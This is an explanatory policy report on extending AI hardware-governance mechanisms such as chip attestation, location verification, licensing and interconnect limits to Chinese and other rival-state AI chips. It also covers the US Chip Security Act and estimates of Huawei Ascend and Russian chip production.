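# Bringing Chinese and other rival-state AI chips under hardware governance

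## What hardware governance is, and why Chinese chips fall outside it

Hardware governance of artificial intelligence is the use of computing hardware to check or enforce rules about how people develop and run AI systems. Its supporters point out that training the most capable models takes very large numbers of specialised chips, sometimes more than 100,000, and that a government can count, inspect or withhold chips in a way that it cannot with data or algorithms. Most proposals assume that an American firm designed the chips. But Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, designs its own AI chips under the name Ascend, and several other Chinese firms also design AI chips. Any agreement between the United States and China on computing power would have to deal with those chips.

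### From design to data centre

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Most of that work is multiplying large grids of numbers. An accelerator does thousands of these multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. The H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) from the American firm Nvidia, is the usual unit of comparison.

A design firm such as Nvidia or Huawei draws the circuits. A fab, which is a chip factory, prints many copies of them on a disc of silicon called a wafer and cuts the wafer into dies. Some dies fail, and the share that work is the yield. A packaging plant then mounts the logic dies, which do the arithmetic, beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the model's numbers and feed them to the logic. Without enough HBM, the logic dies are idle much of the time, so a country making AI accelerators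 needs both. Server makers put the packaged chips on boards, and data-centre operators wire thousands of them together.

A few companies dominate the AI chip supply chain. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) name Nvidia for design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for fabrication and the Dutch firm ASML for chipmaking machines, and note that the leading companies are mostly in the United States and allied countries. High-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them could leave nearly all other electronics alone.

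### How a chip proves what it is

Suppose an inspector wants to check remotely whether a chip is the one its owner declared and whether it is running approved software. The inspector's server sends the chip a random number. A small security processor on the chip takes a fingerprint of the firmware that started up and signs it together with the number, using a secret key that never leaves the chip. The server checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer put on record, then compares the fingerprint with that of the approved firmware. The number is new each time, so the owner cannot replay an old answer.

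This exchange is called attestation. The secret key and the security processor form the chip's root of trust, on which every other security check on the chip depends. At start-up, secure boot lets the chip run only firmware signed by an authorised key, and measured boot records the fingerprint of whatever ran. A trusted execution environment isolates part of the processor so that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter the work inside it.

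The H100 already has most of these parts. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), Nvidia fuses keys into the chip at manufacture, secure boot checks the firmware's signature, and a trusted environment on the server's main processor verifies the attestation reports. But Nvidia built these features to protect cloud customers' data, and they offer little defence against an owner who physically attacks the chip. The version Ansari describes also worked only for a single GPU, while training a leading model takes hundreds or thousands.

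The inspector's example depends on two conditions that matter a great deal for Chinese chips. First, nobody may copy the secret key, because a second device holding it could answer in place of the first. Second, the inspector must trust the manufacturer's list of public keys, which means trusting Nvidia for an H100 and Huawei for an Ascend.

### The main mechanisms

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in or attached to a chip that helps verify or enforce a rule about where or how the chip is used. It does not always need new circuits. O'Gara and colleagues point out that firmware or driver updates can sometimes add one using security features the chip already has. But on a chip with secure boot, only the holder of the signing key can install such an update, so an outsider would need the designer's help to add a mechanism to a finished chip.

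**Location verification** times the challenge described above. A server at a known location, called a landmark, measures the time *t* between sending the number and receiving the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance *d* cannot exceed *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. If a landmark in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and so cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply proves very little, because congestion or an indirect route could explain it, though a regulator might reasonably treat it as suspicious. Using several landmarks narrows the area where the chip could be. Ansari cites an estimate by the researchers Brass and Aarne that a few dozen landmarks would be enough, at a cost below $1 million over several years.

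**Usage reporting** relies on meters in the chip that count clock cycles, arithmetic operations or memory transfers. The chip signs the totals, and a regulator compares them with a compute threshold, the amount of computing above which the rules apply. The H100 has such counters, but they are meant for debugging and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a system that must withstand an adversary. Regulators could also try to infer the type of work from power draw and network traffic. In cooperative data centres, classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but their accuracy when an operator disguises the work is unknown.

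**Licensing** lets a chip run at full performance only while it has a signed digital licence, which covers a fixed amount of computation. Once that amount is used up, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new licence. O'Gara and colleagues describe how to block the obvious ways to cheat. The chip stores the licensor's public key in memory that nobody can change, which prevents forgery. Each licence has a higher serial number than the last, which prevents reuse, and names one device, which prevents sharing. Intel has sold a similar commercial product, Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock functions on chips they already own.

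**Limits on connecting chips** are meant to restrict the clusters that large training runs need. One design lets a fixed group of chips exchange data at full speed and throttles traffic to anything outside it. Another caps the number of partners each chip can have, and only a regulator can raise the cap. Under either design, an adversary who compromises a handful of devices can use them as bridges between groups that are meant to be separate. Training methods are also beginning to need less communication, and Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

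### How ready they are

Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms, some of them legal or administrative, by how close they are to use. "Near-term" means the mechanism still needs engineering but no basic research, and "requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype. Some mechanisms appear twice, once for an easy version and once for a hard one.

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud providers' billing records; workload classification in cooperative settings; coarse power monitoring; trade-data analysis; physical inspection; cloud access control; export controls; compute licensing through reporting |
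| Near-term | Workload classification that resists evasion; identity checks on cloud customers; location tracking in software; chip registries; attestation with commercial hardware; external limits on cluster size; wider supply-chain controls |
| Requires R&D | Location tracking in tamper-resistant hardware; on-chip metering; attestation of workloads; cryptographic proof of training; claims certified by an added "guarantee processor"; attestation that resists a state; off-switches; remote disablement; licences enforced in hardware |
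| Speculative | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval; connection limits built into chips |

Ansari alone made the ratings from the published literature, without consulting a panel of engineers, but their general pattern seems right. Almost everything in the top row would work on any designer's chips, including Chinese ones, if the host state consented. An inspector can count Ascend servers as easily as Nvidia ones, and a power meter works on both. Most of the mechanisms in the third row require the designer to build something into the chip. Ansari thinks these are also the ones a treaty would most need, apart from inspection, and cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely.

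The estimate assumes that chip firms are willing to cooperate and that governments can pressure them. Ansari acknowledges that this pressure depends on advanced manufacturing being concentrated in a few places, and estimates that it could fade by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions or 2036 on optimistic ones. It is already mostly gone for chips that China designs and makes at home.

### What American law can reach

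The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The rules define controlled chips by performance, under classification numbers such as 3A090 and 4A090, and also cover chipmaking machines. The government can use these controls to influence chip design by requiring a firm to add a feature before granting it permission to sell abroad.

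The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered data-centre chips that are exported or change hands abroad, so that diversion to forbidden destinations can be detected. Representative Bill Huizenga offered the text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Qualifying mechanisms include periodic on-site audits, attestations from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, and location checks against a landmark server. The Secretary could later require stronger mechanisms, but the text does not direct anyone to require a kill switch, geofencing or any physical change to a chip to track it.

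As of early December 2026, the bill is close to passing but is not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 in March, according to the bill tracker in The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). By July, lawmakers planned to fold it and two other export bills into the Senate's defence bill, over the Chinese embassy's objections (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one needed and expects the full package within days (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

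The technical demand looks modest. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, but Foster's account fits Ansari's near-term rating for location tracking in software. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, makes the more practical complaint that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, and that an owner with notice can move the evidence.

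None of this obliges Huawei to do anything, because a condition on exports binds only firms that need the export. When Huawei designs a chip in China, has it made there and sells it to a Chinese data centre, no American licensing officer reviews the sale. Washington also has little trade with Huawei left to withdraw, because in 2019 it put the company on its Entity List, the register of firms that need special permission to buy American technology. Controls on chipmaking machines and memory can limit how many Ascend chips Huawei makes, but they cannot put a new circuit or key in the chips it does make. The June text also cannot reach Huawei indirectly through a foreign factory, because it exempts companies that fabricate chips but do not design them.

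Two provisions of the bill reflect this gap. One requires the Secretary to assess the competitiveness of foreign chips every year. The other permits a waiver of the requirements if they unduly burden American firms and conflict with national security, and if export powers have not dealt adequately with a "sufficient volume" of foreign chips outside the rules. Ascend sales in third countries could therefore become a reason to relax the rules on Nvidia. Another of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would instead bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. Blackwell is the generation after the H200, which Washington still allows into China case by case. The ban would reduce the number of chips in China that could carry an American governance feature.

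The Act would be a poor basis for an agreement with China because it excludes chips inside the United States. The Chinese government would therefore learn nothing about those chips, even though the US government would learn something about chips abroad.

Another problem, which no statute could fix, is that Beijing may control the places where Chinese chips are designed, made and packaged. Ansari argues that even a state's laboratories would not find it worthwhile to break open thousands of chips one by one, and that the greater danger from a state is a hidden change at the design firm, the fab or the packaging plant, which then spreads to a whole production run. For an American chip in Chinese hands, all three are outside Beijing's control, but for a domestic Chinese chip they may all be within it. Even if Huawei added every feature in the table, an American inspector would still need to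 find out who else held the keys.

### Three routes to inclusion

Chinese chips could come under hardware governance in three ways, and the obstacles differ.

Under *unilateral adoption*, a state puts governance features in its own chips for its own reasons. Beijing might want secure boot to protect valuable models from theft, or location checks to track chips it has subsidised. This requires no treaty, and the hardware may arrive early. But the features would report to Chinese authorities, and outsiders would benefit only if those authorities shared access and the outsiders had grounds to believe the reports.

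*Reciprocal verification* does not require either side to change its chip designs. The two states agree to check each other's chips, factories or data centres on equal terms, using inspectors, power meters or separate monitoring equipment. This approach suits the mechanisms that are ready now and requires the least work from Huawei's engineers. It requires much more from the two governments, which would have to open sensitive sites to each other and find a way to detect undeclared chips, meaning chips that the agreement covers but nobody reported.

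The most ambitious route is *joint specification*, in which both states write the requirements for the features, examine the resulting designs and share control of the keys. Published designs for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which add a guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure, are a step toward this. One version would allow certain training runs only if all or most of a set of governments approved. Ansari rates such shared approval as speculative and knows of no prototype. The two states would also need to check that the chips leaving the factory matched the agreed design.

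An agreement could combine routes. If China had already built a root of trust into Ascend chips for its own purposes, negotiators could ask for a second key on the same hardware, which is a smaller request than asking for a new chip.

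## How much AI compute China can make for itself

Huawei will probably produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, which together would have less than 4% of the computing power of all the chips Nvidia produces that year. The estimate comes from *Huawei's Roadmap to 2031* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch uses Huawei as a proxy for the whole country and estimates that the company makes about 80% of the AI compute China produces domestically.

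Epoch first works out how many chips Huawei can finish with the memory it can get. It then converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's rated speed by that of an Nvidia H100. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and Huawei's new Ascend 950 about 1,000 trillion, so an Ascend 950 counts as roughly half an H100.

### Memory sets the number of chips

Epoch starts with memory because it thinks Huawei can get more logic dies than it can pair with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). For each source of memory, it considers which chip could use it.

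Half of the 1.5 million chips may need no HBM. These are 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, a number Epoch takes from Huawei's reported shipping plan. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which a model reads the user's whole prompt at once. Prefill is mostly arithmetic, so slow memory does less harm there than in decode, the stage in which the model writes its answer one token at a time and must repeatedly read its weights from memory. Epoch infers that the 950PR uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower kind of memory that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, already produces in quantity. It bases this on the chip's low bandwidth and a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the logic to be HBM. However, Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, list the memory of the 950PR they tested as HBM, so the matter isn't settled.

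The second source is a stockpile of foreign HBM. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks, 16 gigabytes each, before American controls took full effect at the end of 2024. Epoch assumes that 80% went to Huawei, or 10.4 million stacks. In late 2024 and 2025 Huawei made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 Ascend 910Cs, with eight. If a fifth of packages fail in assembly, those chips used up 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same failure rate. Epoch adds another 150,000 because some of the 2025 chips used smuggled HBM instead of the stockpile.

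The third chip, the Ascend 950DT, needs faster memory than the stockpile holds. Epoch estimates that CXMT and a smaller firm, XMC, can supply enough HBM for 240,000 of these chips, and that smugglers can supply enough for 80,000.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Huawei's custom memory, probably close to LPDDR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
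| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The unit counts come from Epoch. The last column converts them to H100-equivalents, multiplying by 0.5 for the 950 and 0.76 for the 910C. The total is about 870,000, close to Epoch's figure of 880,000. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips come to 23 million H100-equivalents, or nearly four per chip. At the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty ranges, Huawei's share reaches 6%.

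Chips with foreign HBM provide roughly two-fifths of Huawei's total, and Epoch expects the HBM stockpile to run out in 2026. The smuggling figure is the least certain in the table. Epoch derived it from unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls it highly speculative.

### Where the logic dies come from

The older 910C counts for more than the 950 because it has more silicon. Both chips contain two logic dies, which measure about 665 square millimetres each in the 910C and about 400 in the 950. Huawei probably shrank the dies because it had to change its supplier.

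Many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of them in violation of export controls. They expected the stockpile to run out by mid-2026. After that, Huawei depends mainly on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, out of China, so SMIC has to build up fine patterns in several passes on older machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next generation of chips, Rubin.

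Yields on an immature process are especially low for large dies. If defects fall evenly across a wafer with density *D*, the share of dies of area *A* with no defects is roughly *e*^(−*DA*), so yield drops exponentially with size. Epoch's example is a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, an 800-square-millimetre die would yield only 12%. The formula gives 18% for a die the size of the 910C's and 35% for one the size of the 950's. More of the smaller dies also fit on each wafer.

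Even so, Patel and colleagues concluded that SMIC would have enough capacity. They estimated that it could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced production. They also noted that in trade talks in 2025, China asked the US to loosen controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. This is good evidence that HBM is the bottleneck, since Chinese officials presumably know what their factories lack.

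### What Chinese memory makers could add by 2030

Production after 2026 therefore depends mostly on CXMT. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many silicon wafers CXMT starts per month for HBM at the end of each year: 5,000 in 2025, 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. It assigns Huawei 75% of the resulting HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it.

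Epoch treats each figure as the rate CXMT reaches in December, not the average for the year, and allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an AI chip. Together, these timing assumptions cut the 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. If CXMT expanded early in the year, the true number could be several hundred thousand higher.

| Case | Huawei's output in H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
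|---|---|---|
| 2026, all memory sources | 880,000 | Under 4% |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | About 120,000 | About 0.5% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM as domestic | About 11 million | About 11% |
| 2030, optimistic case | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

"Chinese HBM only" is narrower than "made only in China" because it leaves out the 950PR. If CXMT supplies that chip's memory, as Epoch thinks it could, Huawei's domestic output in 2026 would be about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's.

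Epoch presents the smuggling case as a bound and calls the quantity, more than $40 billion of smuggled memory in one year, implausible. The 2030 case assumes that Chinese firms start two million memory wafers a month, well above the 1.4 million in some estimates, and devote 30% of them to HBM. It also depends on the Ascend 980, a chip with no published specifications.

More memory doesn't close Huawei's gap with Nvidia, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and its chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte as Huawei's, so the overall gap is nearly 200-fold. By 2028 Nvidia has 11 times as much usable HBM, but its chips do 9 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, so the gap is still about 100-fold. Huawei hopes to get around SMIC's limits by stacking two layers of logic in one chip, a technique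 it calls LogicFolding, but it does not plan to use this in an Ascend chip until 2030.

The gap is narrower in memory bandwidth, which limits how fast a chip can generate tokens. If Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, the total bandwidth of the chips it makes is 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. A 950DT moves 4 terabytes per second, about as much as an H100, though it has half the H100's arithmetic speed. Bandwidth is arguably the better measure for a company that mostly serves models to users, while arithmetic speed is better for training.

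All of this assumes that CXMT is delivering HBM, and recent reports leave room for doubt. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming a source. *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (TechNode, 2026) reports that Huawei will soon disclose a design with twice the data-pin density of the Korean firms' current products, but a design does not show that anyone can manufacture it in volume.

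Huawei's own account also suggests that 1.5 million may be high for 2026. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, told reporters in September that the volume of 950PRs on the market was still fairly small, and that large systems built from the 950DT were in testing, with volume supply due around the end of the year or early 2027 (虎嗅网's *华为发布Peerium计算架构与灵衢总线，昇腾芯片中国市场占有率超英伟达* (2026)). Some of the chips in Epoch's 2026 total may therefore reach customers in 2027.

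### Why published counts differ

Estimates of "Ascend production" often differ in whether they count dies or finished chips. A 910B contains one logic die and a 910C contains two, so a million dies could make a million 910Bs or half a million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to have roughly 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for about a million 910Cs and nearly half a million 910Bs. But they expected it to ship only 805,000 finished chips, 653,000 of them 910Cs, because HBM was short. That would leave about a million dies waiting for memory. Counting each die as a chip would overstate these expected shipments about threefold, and an inspector who estimated output from wafer counts could make the same mistake.

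SemiAnalysis and Epoch both estimate about 800,000 units for 2025, up from SemiAnalysis's figure of 507,000 for 2024. SemiAnalysis rejected an earlier reported figure of 200,000 for 2025 as far too low. For 2026, it predicted that CXMT's memory would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, close to Epoch's 240,000. The two seem to disagree about 2026 because SemiAnalysis also predicted that production would fall below a million unless Huawei found more foreign HBM, but it did not foresee the 950PR. It had dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for leading language models, and Huawei then designed the 950PR for the one stage of the work where slow memory matters less.

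Epoch notes that its figure of 1.5 million matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of Huawei's expected shipments. The match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because half of Epoch's total comes from a reported Huawei plan.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is more pessimistic about Huawei. It calculates that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave the company below half of Nvidia's output. It also estimates that if Washington allowed three million Nvidia H200s into China in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so those imports would equal more than three times Epoch's figure for Huawei's total production that year.

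Finished chips with the same name also differ. Shan and Patel found many variants of the 950, with different core counts and memory stack heights. They attribute most of this variation to the small share of dies and memory stacks that meet the target specification. Huawei sorts the dies and stacks by quality and pairs weaker memory with weaker logic. An estimate of total compute that assumes every 950 runs at its full rated speed will therefore be somewhat too high.

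### Other Chinese designers

Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are all increasing production of their own AI chips. Epoch does not model these companies individually. But if Huawei accounts for 80% of domestic compute, its 880,000 H100-equivalents imply about 220,000 for all other Chinese chipmakers, and a national total of about 1.1 million.

These firms compete with Huawei for the same scarce inputs. In Epoch's projection, their share of CXMT's HBM rises from 25% in 2026 to 35% in 2028. They may also soon have more capacity for making logic dies, because Huawei is building its own fabs. Patel and colleagues expected this to free capacity at SMIC for Cambricon, whose chips are popular with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. For the next few years, China's total output of AI compute will depend on the supply of memory, so when one Chinese designer makes more chips, others will mostly have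 to make fewer.

### What the chips do in practice

Ascend chips now serve a leading Chinese model to the public at scale. On 1 December 2026, the AI company DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950, and said the system was already handling substantial live traffic (TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026)). Over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens of input. The median user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token of the answer, and the rest followed at about 138 tokens per second.

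Those are good speeds, but the chips processed only a small part of the average 98,000-token request in that quarter of a second. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal Phoenix, gives more of DeepSeek's data. The hardware was the 950DT, and 97.2% of input tokens were already cached from earlier requests, which left fewer than 3,000 new tokens in an average request. Each card processed about 26,000 new tokens per second at full load. DeepSeek's figure of 930,000 per second includes cached tokens.

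Chinese chips have a weaker record in training. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but, according to Epoch AI, could not complete a run even after Huawei sent engineers, so it went back to Nvidia. Software was a large part of the problem. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the programming tools for Chinese chips are bug-prone and poorly documented, and Chinese developers are likely to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. In September 2026 leading Chinese labs still trained largely on Nvidia chips and relied more on domestic chips to run finished models (The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026)).

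This may soon change. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is technically plausible. Xu said that the 950DT had done very well in training tests and that many Chinese models would be trained on it from 2027. Xu has an obvious interest in saying so, but DeepSeek has also had its own engineers rewrite its core software for Ascend. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028.

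Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia links 72 chips in its standard high-speed group, while Huawei's current system links 384 and its next one is meant to link 8,192. Distant chips in the larger system have to share connections, and Huawei has not published measurements showing how much this slows them down. At its annual conference in September, the company said it had shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers, and it scheduled two new chips, the 960DT and 960PR, for the first and third quarters of 2027 respectively (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips as it targets Nvidia* (2026)). The 960DT, the training version, is now due three quarters earlier than previously planned (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026)).

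An earlier launch does not increase the supply of memory. Huawei has raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing scarce components, and Xu told reporters that the company sells whatever it can produce. Xu expected global supply and demand for AI chips to balance around 2029, though China might take longer. Xu also said that Ascend's share of the Chinese market had probably overtaken Nvidia's, as far as Huawei could measure.

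Two large projects show how tight the supply is. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half the number Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei is also deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 cards (凤凰网's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026)). If those are also 950DTs, the two projects need about 100,000 more than Epoch's estimate.

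### One data centre from above

Satellite images offer a partial check on the production figures. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye identified four buildings with dense cooling equipment and estimated how much heat it could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could draw. Blurred fan blades and water vapour above the cooling towers showed which buildings were running.

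The images cannot show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye assumed that each building holds whatever Huawei was selling about four months before it opened. That gives roughly 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs in the three buildings now operating, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The 910Cs would be about 11% of all those Huawei had sold. Because the estimate relies on Epoch's sales data, it can show that those data are plausible but cannot independently confirm them.

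An agreement on major training runs would have to cover a cluster of that size, though the cluster has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the fourth building will bring the site to 104,000 H100-equivalents by the end of December. A fifth, with room for 100,000 Ascend 950s, should raise that to 141,000 in early 2028.

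## What Russia, Iran and North Korea can make

None of these three states can make a competitive AI accelerator. Russia designs some accelerators, but its fabs are about two decades behind the leading edge. Iran and North Korea have no known commercial production of advanced chips. All three get almost all their AI compute from abroad.

| | Russia | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best process its fabs run in volume | 90 nm, with most output older | None known beyond laboratories | None known beyond a pilot plant from the 1980s |
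| AI accelerators it has designed | NTC Module's NMQuad; small chips for robots and embedded systems | No data-centre chip known | None known |
| Where those designs are made | Abroad, for NMQuad | – | – |
| AI compute it holds | At least 1,400 H100-equivalents, probably several thousand | Unknown, probably small | Unknown, probably very small |

### Russia's factories

Engineers label chipmaking processes in nanometres (nm), a length that once matched the smallest feature on the chip, and smaller numbers mean denser circuits. SMIC makes Huawei's dies on a 7 nm-class process. Mikron, Russia's largest chipmaker, has 180 nm and 90 nm processes, both licensed from the European firm STMicroelectronics, and most of its business comes from its older processes.

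Mikron doesn't seem to have much money for anything newer. It has pledged property and equipment as security for 11.6 billion roubles in loans, most of which went on refinancing old debt, according to CNews' *Чипмейкер №1 заложил недвижимость и оборудование* (2026).

Dexter (2026) reports in *В России запустят крупную фабрику мощностью 15 тыс. пластин в месяц* that a second large plant will process 15,000 wafers a month at 250 nm and 130 nm, with a 90 nm process still in development. This appears to be the Fab-200 of NM-Tech, a company in Zelenograd, near Moscow. CNews expects the plant to reach full capacity in 2028. It also notes that NM-Tech has tried to conceal its projects since 2022, so outsiders know less about it than about Mikron.

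Russia's plans for more advanced processes extend to 2036. Element, the country's largest electronics producer, wants to build a 55–40 nm plant in Tatarstan and has found "technology donors" in China, according to CNews' *«Элемент» строит современный завод по производству чипов 55-40 нм* (2026). Dexter's *В России планируют производство 28-нанометровых чипов* (2026) reports that a move to 28 nm would follow five years after that. China's SMIC began volume production at 14 nm in 2019, while a strategy document that CNews obtained schedules preparatory work on a Russian 14 nm fab for 2027 to 2029 and the end of construction by 2036.

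Russia also lacks the machines. In 2025 Moscow announced the country's first lithography machine, developed with the Belarusian firm Planar. It prints features of 350 nm. A 130 nm version was due in 2026, and the official goal is 65 nm by 2030. CNews reports that a planned chip plant at Alabuga, also in Tatarstan, is recruiting people who can get foreign equipment running, including machines from ASML. That suggests the planners don't expect domestic tools in time.

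### Russian designs, foreign fabs

Russian engineers can design much better chips than Russian fabs can make. The best-known Russian processors, MCST's Elbrus and Baikal Electronics' Baikal, are general-purpose chips. TSMC made the modern versions at 28 nm and 16 nm, but stopped after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Russian fab Mikron once made a two-core Elbrus at 90 nm, which ran at 300 megahertz, about a tenth of the clock speed of a modern server processor.

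The closest thing to a Russian data-centre accelerator is the NMQuad, a card from the Moscow design house NTC Module. Its four chips are designed for a 28 nm process, which no Russian fab runs. Together they perform about 2 trillion 32-bit operations per second. An H100 performs 67 trillion, and far more at the lower precision that AI training mostly uses. In November 2026 Module and the Russian server maker E-Flops confirmed that the card works in E-Flops servers, according to CNews' *«Е-Флопс» и НТЦ «Модуль» подтвердили совместимость модульных серверов М1 и М2* (2026), but this does not show how many cards Module can obtain. In June the industry ministry had fined Module 290 million roubles for failing to deliver a radiation-resistant processor, according to CNews' *Власти оштрафовали дизайн-центр на 290 миллионов за срыв разработки чипа* (2026).

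Other recent announcements concern smaller chips or early research. In July, a Moscow firm presented the LinQ HX, which CNews describes as the country's first neural-network accelerator. In October, another company, HiTech, was integrating an accelerator for embedded systems with Russian software (CNews). Participants in an industry round table have proposed a Russian platform for heavy computing built from chiplets, which are small dies combined in one package (CNews).

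Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and the developer of its flagship language model, GigaChat, has a prototype processor that calculates with light. It performs more than a billion matrix multiplications per second, according to Xinhua's *Sberbank unveils Russia's first optical computing processor for AI* (2026). How much computation that represents depends on the size of the matrices, which Xinhua does not give. If each operation multiplies a 16-by-16 matrix by a vector, the prototype has less than a thousandth of an H100's speed. To match an H100, it would need matrices of about 1,000 by 1,000.

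In October 2026 a working group under a Russian government subcommission proposed allowing foreign GPUs in critical infrastructure and state information systems, because there are no domestic ones (CNews). It proposed this even though the Russian state has spent years trying to get foreign hardware out of those systems.

### Why more old chips are not enough

A country with old fabs might try to compensate by making many more chips. One way to test this is to estimate what an older process would need to match the 54.2 billion transistors in Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip from 2020. Nvidia sold large graphics chips at 90 nm (the GeForce 8800 GTX) and 65 nm (the GTX 280), so the estimate can use real density and power figures. It assumes each die is as big as a standard lithography machine can print, about 858 square millimetres.

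| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 7 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimetre | 1.4 million | 2.4 million | 66 million |
| Silicon for 54.2 billion transistors | 38,500 mm² | 22,300 mm² | 826 mm² |
| Dies | 45 | 26 | 1 |
| Power | 12 kW | 9 kW | 0.4 kW |

The power figures are rough because they include memory and compare chips with different architectures, but the gap between 90 nm and 7 nm is about 30-fold, which leaves plenty of room for error. Clock speeds barely differ. The arithmetic units of the 8800 GTX ran at 1.35 gigahertz, and the A100 runs at 1.41.

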